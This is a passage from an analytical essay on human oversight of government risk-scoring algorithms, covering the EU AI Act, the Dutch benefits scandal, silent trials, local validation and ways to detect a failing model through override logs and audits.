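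A provider of a high-risk benefits tool can't avoid the rules on data and testing by promising that a caseworker will read every score, because the law requires human review in addition to those rules.

Laux and Ruschemeier still see a gap in Article 6(3), which lets providers decide that some systems in sensitive fields are not high-risk. One exception covers systems that check an assessment a person has already completed and are not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that reviewers may defer to such a system anyway, and that nobody checks the provider's claim before the system goes on sale. But under the Act as adopted in 2024, a system in these fields is always high-risk if it profiles people. This rule should cover most tools that score defendants or benefit claimants, so the gap is probably larger for other kinds of software.

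### Officials who did not know why a file was flagged

A reviewer can do little without knowing the reason for a score, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows. Amnesty International reports in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who checked the flagged applications by hand received no information about why an application had a high score.

In form, this was still real human review. For years, the tax authority could also make a family repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the family's own contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

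Review can be accurate in every case and still result in discrimination. Suppose 1,000 Dutch citizens and 1,000 other residents apply, and 20 per cent of each group have made a small mistake. The model flags 50 of the citizens and 200 of the others. Officials find every mistake in the flagged files and never invent one.

| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a mistake | 200 | 200 |
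| Applications flagged | 50 | 200 |
| Mistakes found | 10 | 40 |
| Mistakes never found | 190 | 160 |

Dutch citizens and other applicants made the same number of mistakes, and every finding is correct, but four times as many of the other applicants have to repay money. The officials have no reason to suspect the model, because one in five of the files it flags contains a mistake. They would need to check some unflagged files to learn that the model is no better than picking at random. Anyone who looked only at the results would see that 80 per cent of the known mistakes came from people without Dutch citizenship, and might take this as a reason to keep flagging them.

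A reviewer who knows the reason for a score may still fail to correct it. In one experiment described earlier, people who could see how a model worked were worse at catching its large mistakes. But a note that citizenship had raised the score would at least have given the Dutch officials something specific to object to.

The case also shows how the legal tests differ. The officials' work would have satisfied a rule against decisions made without any human involvement. Under *SCHUFA*, a court would have to ask how strongly they drew on the score, which is difficult to answer when a model chooses the files and a person decides what is wrong with them. Article 14 of the AI Act would have been more useful because it requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output correctly, which is hardly possible when a high score comes without an explanation.

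### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by what they emphasise.

| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
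| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on government use of face recognition |

He argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions do nothing in many of the cases that cause public anger, such as bail and child protection, because an official already makes the final decision. None of the documents that require meaningful input defines it precisely. Most of the evidence he reviews suggests that people are bad at judging when to override an algorithm, so giving them more discretion may not help.

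His other objection is that oversight makes bad tools look acceptable. Of the 14 documents that emphasise discretion, ten concern American risk tools, and some come from the tools' developers or the agencies that use them. The developer of COMPAS acknowledged that the tool makes mistakes and told staff to override it where appropriate. Allegheny County said that its child protection tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. Indiana's supreme court, like Wisconsin's, allowed risk scores at sentencing and relied on trial judges to weigh them properly.

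Green's evidence about reviewers needs some qualification. The Colorado trial, which came out after his article, suggests that teams can use a score well when they know something important that the score leaves out. He also acknowledges the finding that Allegheny's staff caught many wrong scores. But the bail and laboratory studies mostly support him. A legislature that wants to rely on reviewers should therefore have evidence about those particular reviewers.

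The claim that oversight legitimises bad tools is harder to test. Agencies do use human discretion to defend their tools, as the Allegheny statement shows, but they might have kept the tools even without this defence. They could have defended them on grounds of cost, or by comparing them with unaided officials.

### Moral crumple zones

The front of a car is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can similarly protect the system and the organisation behind it by taking the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened.

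One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made serious mistakes and got much of the blame, although their instruments had misled them.

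If a child comes to harm after a caseworker accepts a low risk score from a badly calibrated tool, investigators can point to her training, her authority to override the score and her signature. They may not ask whether anybody had tested the tool on local families. She could not have discovered the problem from one file, so blaming her will not lead anyone to fix it.

But blaming the reviewer is sometimes fair. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* and the detective who sought a warrant for Angela Lipps could both have checked before they acted. Before blaming a reviewer, a court or an employer should find out whether a careful person with the same information and time could have caught the error.

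Human reviewers can also shift blame to the tool. On Albright's reading of the Kentucky reform, judges released more people because they could blame the recommendation if something went wrong. If the vendor can plausibly say that the judge made the decision, and the judge that she followed the recommendation, neither has much reason to find out whether the tool works.

### Nine jobs for one person

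Crootof and Kaminski, writing with Nicholson Price, trace many of these problems to laws that add a human without saying what the human is for. They describe nine kinds of role:

- correcting errors, bias or a poor fit with the situation
- providing a backup when the system fails
- giving reasons for the decision
- protecting the dignity of the person it affects
- being accountable for it
- standing in for human values, or showing that somebody has dealt with a concern
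- slowing the process down
- keeping a person in work (the "warm body" role)
- helping people to use the system.

Different roles in human review need different people and working conditions. Someone who corrects errors needs time, information that the tool lacks and, ideally, feedback. Someone who protects an applicant's dignity needs to meet the applicant but may not need to see the score. Slowing the process down is useful before an arrest but can be harmful when a child is in immediate danger.

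If a law doesn't specify the human reviewer's role, an agency can claim success in whichever role is easiest to fill. A benefits office might hire a reviewer to correct errors, give her two minutes per file, and later defend the arrangement by saying that every claimant had a human decision-maker. She couldn't have corrected much in that time. Crootof and Kaminski use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate human involvement. The final Act lists what overseers must be able to do, but it still leaves a lot of room to decide what their role is.

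### Reasons to keep a reviewer who does not improve accuracy

Most of the evidence about reviewers concerns accuracy, but human involvement can be valuable for other reasons, such as contestability, which means that people can challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. For example, a man whose score counts a dismissed charge needs to reach someone who can check the record and change the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act supports this by letting people ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role in certain significant decisions.

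Contesting a decision can also make it more accurate, because the person brings information that the tool never had, which seems to help reviewers most. Alvi Choudhury offered evidence that he had been at work in Southampton, and a quick check of it might have spared him most of his ten hours in custody. Green objects that a right to ask for human review helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and that the review usually comes after the harm. This objection is a weak reason to abolish the right, but a good reason to make challenges easier and faster and to have agencies review their most harmful decisions without waiting for a complaint.

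Another reason for human review is dignity. A defendant may reasonably want to speak to the person who is about to jail him, even if nothing he says will change the outcome. Green cites research in which people found machine evaluation dehumanising. He also argues that some decisions require individual moral judgment, so a prediction can't settle them. The Virginia judges who were lenient with young people were making that kind of judgment.

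However, human review meant to protect dignity can harm the people being judged. By the rough estimate for the mid-Atlantic city, judges jailed about 20 people in every 1,000 who would have caused no trouble and whom the tool would have released. It is hard to argue that jailing those people showed them more respect. A court could often protect dignity with less harm by giving every defendant a proper hearing and requiring strong reasons before a judge detains someone whom a well-tested tool recommends releasing.

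A third reason is that someone should have to answer for the decision. A judge can give reasons, an appeal court can reject them, and voters or legislators can remove officials who abuse their power. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error so that people keep the power to decide. A legislature can legitimately make that choice, but it should say how many extra mistakes it is willing to accept.

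The person who answers for a decision also needs control over whatever went wrong. A caseworker can answer for ignoring a document in the file, but the director should answer for the tool's calibration, because the director bought the tool, set the caseloads and decided whether to pay for a local test.

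## Ways to make oversight detect a failing model

A director who is responsible for a tool's calibration needs a way to find out when it is wrong. Reviewers can rarely tell her, because they see one case at a time. She has to collect the evidence separately, preferably before any official acts on a score.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, staff run the finished tool on new cases as they arrive but hide its output from the people who make the decisions. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent trials in medicine across 16 countries.

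*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial in Toronto of a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction that will need surgery. The model did well on held-out images from the original collection. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran it on new patients without showing the doctors its predictions, and it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

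| Test | AUC | Unobstructed kidneys wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the original collection | 0.90 | 31% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% |
| Same patients, model adjusted for age and side of the body | 0.51 | 100% |
| Same patients, original model, images converted to the old file format | 0.84 | 74% |
| Second silent trial, new patients, retrained model | 0.92 | 48% |

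The main cause of the problem was that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger and more often had the obstruction on the right. Both differences were statistically significant, but adjusting for them hardly helped. A court could easily have a similar problem. If a jail's new software stored pending charges under a code that the bail tool didn't read, every defendant would seem to have no pending charges, and many scores would be too low.

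Converting the files restored most of the model's ranking ability, but at the old threshold the model still flagged about three-quarters of the healthy kidneys. The researchers had also found the fix by trying it on the first trial's patients, so they needed a second trial to show that it worked on other patients.

Amsterdam seems to have skipped that second trial. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city first ran its model on about a year of recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, and this revealed the bias against people without Dutch citizenship. The developers then reweighted the training data, but Lighthouse describes no further silent run on new applications before the live pilot, in which the bias reversed.

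The pilot also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. Lighthouse suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's old process had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Because the model completely replaced the old process during the pilot, the city had no current figures from its caseworkers to compare with the model's results. The city could have avoided this by leaving a random share of applications to caseworkers.

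A silent trial in a bail court would have one clear advantage over testing a tool already in use, because judges cannot be influenced by a score they don't see. But the outcomes of detained people would still be missing. In the county with no bus, a silent trial would have shown the tool to be perfectly calibrated.

The main drawback of a silent trial is that staff have to score people for months before anyone benefits. There is also no agreed standard for what counts as one. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that hospitals run silent trials in very different ways and lack clear guidelines. A vendor's claim to have completed one therefore means little unless the vendor states what the trial measured and what result would have stopped the launch.

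### Testing in every place, repeatedly

*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model's good result at one site should never be enough to rely on it at another. Researchers often choose outside test data because the data are easy to get. Two hospitals with similar patients may also have different equipment and routines.

The problem is worst for models with "operational inputs", meaning inputs that reflect how an institution works. Youssef and colleagues question whether a model that predicts hospital readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. In a bail tool, the number of past missed hearings is an operational input because it depends partly on whether the court sends reminders and how its clerks treat lateness.

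One proposal is to test a model locally before every deployment and regularly afterwards, and to adjust it when its accuracy drops. Software companies already work this way, and Epic has moved towards this approach by fitting the new version of its sepsis model to each hospital's patients.

The article makes an argument but reports no experiment, and it goes too far in suggesting that outside tests may not be necessary. A county choosing its first tool may have no usable records, so results from other counties are the best evidence it has. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* offers a sensible compromise for hospitals, in which local tests may be enough to show that a model predicts well in one institution, but tests across several become important when people want to use it more widely.

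Repeated tests also get harder to interpret once officials use the tool, because their decisions start to change the outcomes. A county should keep the results of its silent trial as a baseline from before officials used the tool.

### Counties with few outcomes

A small test can be misleading. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients whose predicted risk was below 5 per cent, the apparent risk ranged from about zero to 30 per cent across the tests.

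A common rule of thumb is that estimating an AUC takes at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it, and drawing a calibration curve takes at least 200 of each. Riley and colleagues treat these numbers as a starting point, because the right sample size also depends on the model and the setting. But many counties cannot realistically collect that many cases. If 20 per cent of released people miss court, a county needs to release 1,000 people to get 200 who miss court. If 5 per cent are arrested for a new violent offence, it needs to release 4,000 to get 200 who are arrested. A county that releases 300 people a year would take over three years to reach 1,000 and over 13 years to reach 4,000.

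California's courts got larger samples by pooling counties that used the same tool. In its *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021), the state's Judicial Council started with 134,253 assessed bookings but could use only 23,353, because the others involved people who stayed in jail, cases that were still open or records that did not match. It published general results for a tool only if it had more than 200 cases, and did not validate one version of a Virginia tool because it had too little data. The 200-case threshold is low, because at a 20 per cent failure rate 200 cases contain about 40 failures, well short of the 100 in the rule of thumb.

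Pooling records also hides local differences. The council tested the PSA on combined records from five counties, including Los Angeles and rural Calaveras, so the result may be a poor measure of how the PSA performs in Calaveras.

A small county can instead start from the pooled rate and adjust it as its own outcomes accumulate. Suppose 20 per cent of people with a certain score miss court in the pooled data, and the county treats that figure as if it came from 100 local cases. It then observes that 15 of 50 local people with that score miss court. Its new estimate is (20 + 15)/150, or 23 per cent, compared with 30 per cent from its own sample alone. If its local total later reaches 150 out of 500, the estimate rises to 28 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of 100, and a lower number should be used if rates vary widely between counties.

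Cost and delay are also problems. In 2023, the research organisation Policy Research (PRA) began testing the PSA in Pennington County, South Dakota, with a grant from the MacArthur Foundation. The test used 4,570 cases from June 2018 to December 2021. PRA's full report, *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), came out when the newest cases were more than three years old.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

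If a local test finds only poor calibration, the county can recalibrate the tool and check the new probabilities on later cases. For poor ranking, the county needs a minimum level of performance for using the tool. It should put that minimum in writing before it sees the results, because afterwards it could easily find a reason to accept a slightly worse number.

The rule also has to cover uncertain results. Suppose the minimum AUC is 0.60, and a test gives 0.64 with a margin of error of 0.05. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.69. The tool fails if the county requires the whole range to be above the minimum, but passes if the county stops using it only when the whole range is below the minimum. A small county could hardly ever use a tool under the first rule and would hardly ever have to stop using one under the second.

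The stricter rule makes more sense for a tool that can send people to jail, and the looser one for a tool that can only get them released.

### Withholding the score

A tool that is accurate on average may still be unreliable for unusual people, and its developers can have it give no score in those cases. One method measures how far a new defendant is from the most similar records in the training data. The tool withholds the score if that distance is greater than the distance between 99 per cent of the training records and their own nearest neighbours. In a population like the one in the training data, about 1 per cent of defendants would get no score. If that share rises to 8 per cent, the county has an early warning that its defendants have changed.

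A related method, learning to defer, also considers how good the reviewer is. Using past cases, developers estimate how often the model and the people are wrong about cases with facts x. They also choose a cost c for a person's time, measured on the same scale as errors. The system sends a case to a person when:

person's error rate(x) + c < model's error rate(x)

Suppose a case goes to a judge only when the judge's error rate plus c is lower than the model's, and c is 5 percentage points. For defendants with a long local record, the model is wrong 15 per cent of the time and judges 25 per cent, so the model handles the case. For people new to the state, the model is wrong 40 per cent of the time and judges 30 per cent, so the case goes to a judge, because 30 plus 5 is less than 40. Developers can also train the model and the deferral rule together, so that training focuses on the cases the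 model will keep. In a court where a judge decides every case anyway, deferring means hiding the model's score from the judge.

This rule can fail when the tool is used on a new population, because both error rates come from the old one. Suppose that in a new county the model is wrong about 35 per cent of people with long local records. Judges would now do better on these cases, but the rule still uses the old figure of 15 per cent and leaves them with the model. Measuring distance from the training data would not help either, because these defendants look exactly like the old ones and differ only in their behaviour.

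The county also cannot rely on the model's confidence. Many models add up weights for each fact, and the total keeps growing as values go beyond the range of the training data. If nobody in that data had missed more than four hearings, a defendant who has missed twelve will get a very confident prediction even though the data included no comparable person.

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) tested common ways of measuring a model's confidence when images were corrupted, showed unfamiliar forms of a disease or came from a new clinic. None reliably prevented silent failures, in which the model is wrong and its confidence score does not indicate the error. Better methods may exist now, but no method can detect a change in behaviour from inputs that have stayed the same.

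People who were rare in the training data will also have their scores withheld most often, and will then depend entirely on the judge. That protects them from a bad prediction, but in the mid-Atlantic city it would have left them with judges who mostly did worse than the tool.

### What the reviewer writes and knows beforehand

An agency can have reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the model's score and a final one afterwards. The two entries show which decisions the score changed. Without the first entry, nobody can distinguish a judge who independently agrees with the tool from one who defers to it. The same procedure would help with face matches if the second officer recorded an answer before learning the first officer's.

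In a bail court, the record would be most useful when the score leads a judge to release someone she had meant to detain, because the county then learns the outcome. But the extra step takes time, and one minute is a fifth of a five-minute hearing. A judge in a hurry may enter anything to get to the score. None of the bail or child protection studies described earlier tested this procedure, so its effect on decisions is unknown.

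Telling reviewers which facts the tool lacks is cheaper. The training in Colorado did this, although the trial did not isolate its effect. The information should be specific: "This tool has no information about how the defendant will get to court" gives a judge a question to ask, unlike Wisconsin's caution that nobody has validated the tool locally. But a judge may then give the missing fact too much weight, as the weaker mid-Atlantic judges did with telephone numbers. If the county knows how much a fact changes the risk, it should tell the judge that too.

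### Tracking outcomes and inputs

Once a tool is in use, an analyst can compare the number of failures it predicted each month with the number that occurred, for each court and each group of defendants. A guide to the AI Act's oversight rules from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), recommends showing this kind of information to staff. In its example of a tool for awarding social aid, the people responsible can see how closely the system's predictions of hardship have matched later outcomes, and whether similar families get similar predictions. The guide isn't legally binding, but it covers outcomes, which Article 14 does not mention.

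Frequent checks produce false alarms. An analyst who checks 20 courts and groups every month makes 240 comparisons a year. If each has a 4.6 per cent chance of being at least two standard deviations off by luck, about 11 will look suspicious even when the tool is perfectly calibrated. Requiring a larger gap reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real failures.

Failures are even harder to detect for small groups. Violette Cloud, interviewed in PRA's *Do Pretrial Risk Assessments Perform Equitably for All?* (2024), says that studies usually include very few Native Americans, so a county may need to combine several years of their records and accept that it will detect a failure later.

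Outcomes also arrive late, and the earliest are unrepresentative. A defendant whose case ends in six weeks has less time to miss a hearing than one whose case takes a year, so an analyst who counts only finished cases will tend to underestimate missed hearings in the most recent months.

A model's inputs are available immediately, so an analyst can compare the share of defendants with a pending charge this month with the share last year, or train a second model to distinguish old records from new ones. STRONG-R's developers used the second method to distinguish Washington records from Tennessee records. If the second model does no better than chance, the inputs probably haven't changed much. *dashi* (2026) describes a software library that characterises such changes in medical data.

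A check on file formats would have caught the main fault in the Toronto model on the first day. But a person needs to investigate alarms about inputs, because some changes hardly matter, as with the change in the Toronto patients' ages. Input checks can also miss a failure. In the county with no bus, the tool would have become badly wrong while its inputs stayed the same.

### Override logs and planted errors

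AESIA advises recording both what a system proposed and what the responsible person finally did. The agency can use these records to calculate an override rate, but the rate is of little use without the reviewers' reasons. A useful form would have reviewers record whether they found a wrong input, knew a fact that the tool lacks, or disagreed with how much weight the tool gave a factor.

In the county with no bus, judges detained 600 people whose scores were low. If the judges had recorded their reasons from a list, "no way to get to court" would have appeared hundreds of times, and someone might have noticed that the tool had no input for it. The county would then have known what to investigate, although the records would not have proved that the judges were right about the risk.

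Reviewers who must explain only their disagreements have a reason to agree. The agency can reduce this incentive by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the reviewer accepted the score. It will also need to read the answers, since a log that mostly repeats "flight risk" is almost useless.

The agency can test whether reviewers notice errors by planting some. AESIA calls this a "forced error" mode. The system is set to produce some wrong outputs, such as an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official must spot the mistake and enter the right amount. The guide restricts this to test environments, because a planted error in live work could cause a real one. Even if the agency planned to reveal each planted error before the decision took effect, a family could lose money if that step failed.

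The agency has to mix correct outputs with the planted errors and count how many correct ones reviewers reject, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. It also needs enough cases to estimate the detection rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent.

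People are probably more alert during a test than on a busy afternoon, so the results will tend to overstate how well they usually perform. Planted errors also work only for mistakes visible in a single file. To test whether anyone would notice poor calibration, the agency could give its analyst a year of invented outcomes from a badly calibrated tool and see how long she takes to report the problem.

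### Random checks and their limits

An agency should also audit a random sample of finished cases, including those the tool did not flag. Such an audit would have exposed the useless model in the earlier example based on the Dutch benefits scandal.

Amsterdam's silent test had a weakness of this kind because the experts reinvestigated only the applications that the model had flagged. This worked well for finding people it had wrongly flagged, but poorly for finding mistakes it had missed.

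Rereading a file is usually acceptable, but making a decision about a person at random may not be. If the law requires a judge to decide each defendant's case on its own facts, she cannot choose by lottery who goes to jail. An agency may need some ground for suspicion before it enters a family's home. The law can also require an investigation, as Colorado does for certain reports whatever their score.

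Even where a lottery is legal, it may harm the wrong people. Random release benefits the defendant but may put other people at risk. Random investigation burdens the person investigated. Amsterdam's investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, which is a lot to impose on someone just to improve a model. The case for a lottery is strongest when the law allows either decision, the reviewer is undecided and the harm from a mistake is small and reversible.

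When an agency can't use a lottery, it can still compare lenient and strict reviewers, or recheck files without any consequences for the people in them. It should then publish a range for its error rate that accounts for the missing outcomes, because a single figure would imply more precision than the data support.

### Green's proposal for public approval

All these checks depend on an institution that wants to know whether its model is failing. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and show evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the proposed form of human oversight works. The agency could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. It would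 then publish its case, and could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the case.

Green's proposal reverses the usual burden of proof. Most of the policies he surveyed let an agency use a tool because a person is involved, and require critics to show that the person is ineffective. Under the proposal, a county that wanted judges to correct an imported bail tool would need evidence that judges can do so.

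One objection to Green's rule is that the evidence can't exist yet, because nobody knows how a county's judges will respond to a tool until they have used it. Silent trials and planted errors provide some evidence in advance, but the Colorado result came from a randomised trial with real families. To be workable, the rule would have to allow limited trials with a fixed end date before full approval.

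Delaying a tool that is better than the judges also harms people, because some will sit in jail during the review who would otherwise have gone home. Judges working without the tool don't have to justify their methods to anyone. Green's rule would be fairer if agencies also had to publish error rates for their existing process, which would show how much harm a delay does.

A more serious difficulty is capacity, since a county that releases 300 people a year cannot run a convincing trial of its own reviewers. It would have to rely on evidence from elsewhere, but reviewers may differ between counties as much as defendants do. A state agency could run trials across many counties and lend them an analyst. Without that help, Green's rule might limit the use of algorithms to large cities, although in his view a county that can't check a tool shouldn't use it.

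Public approval also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Amsterdam was unusually open. Its entry *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists several impact assessments, three stages of human review and training against automation bias. The city also claimed there that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff. The public could well have approved such a proposal. The pilot's results then contradicted both claims, and the city stopped. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the tool as out of use but still lists both claims as advantages.

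Approval would therefore have to expire unless the agency produced new results, and someone would need the power to act on those results before it expired. For *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) interviewed people in the financial industry and found that standard monitoring practices focus on the software and its technical measures and leave out the people, rules and decisions around it. An alert may reach an engineer who can retrain the model but cannot change a judge's instructions or a caseworker's workload.

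There is little evidence about how well any organisation manages this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI after deployment, found many proposals for assigning responsibility and retiring models, but few direct studies of how hospitals do either. A county could begin by naming one official who receives the monthly figures and has the authority to switch off the tool.
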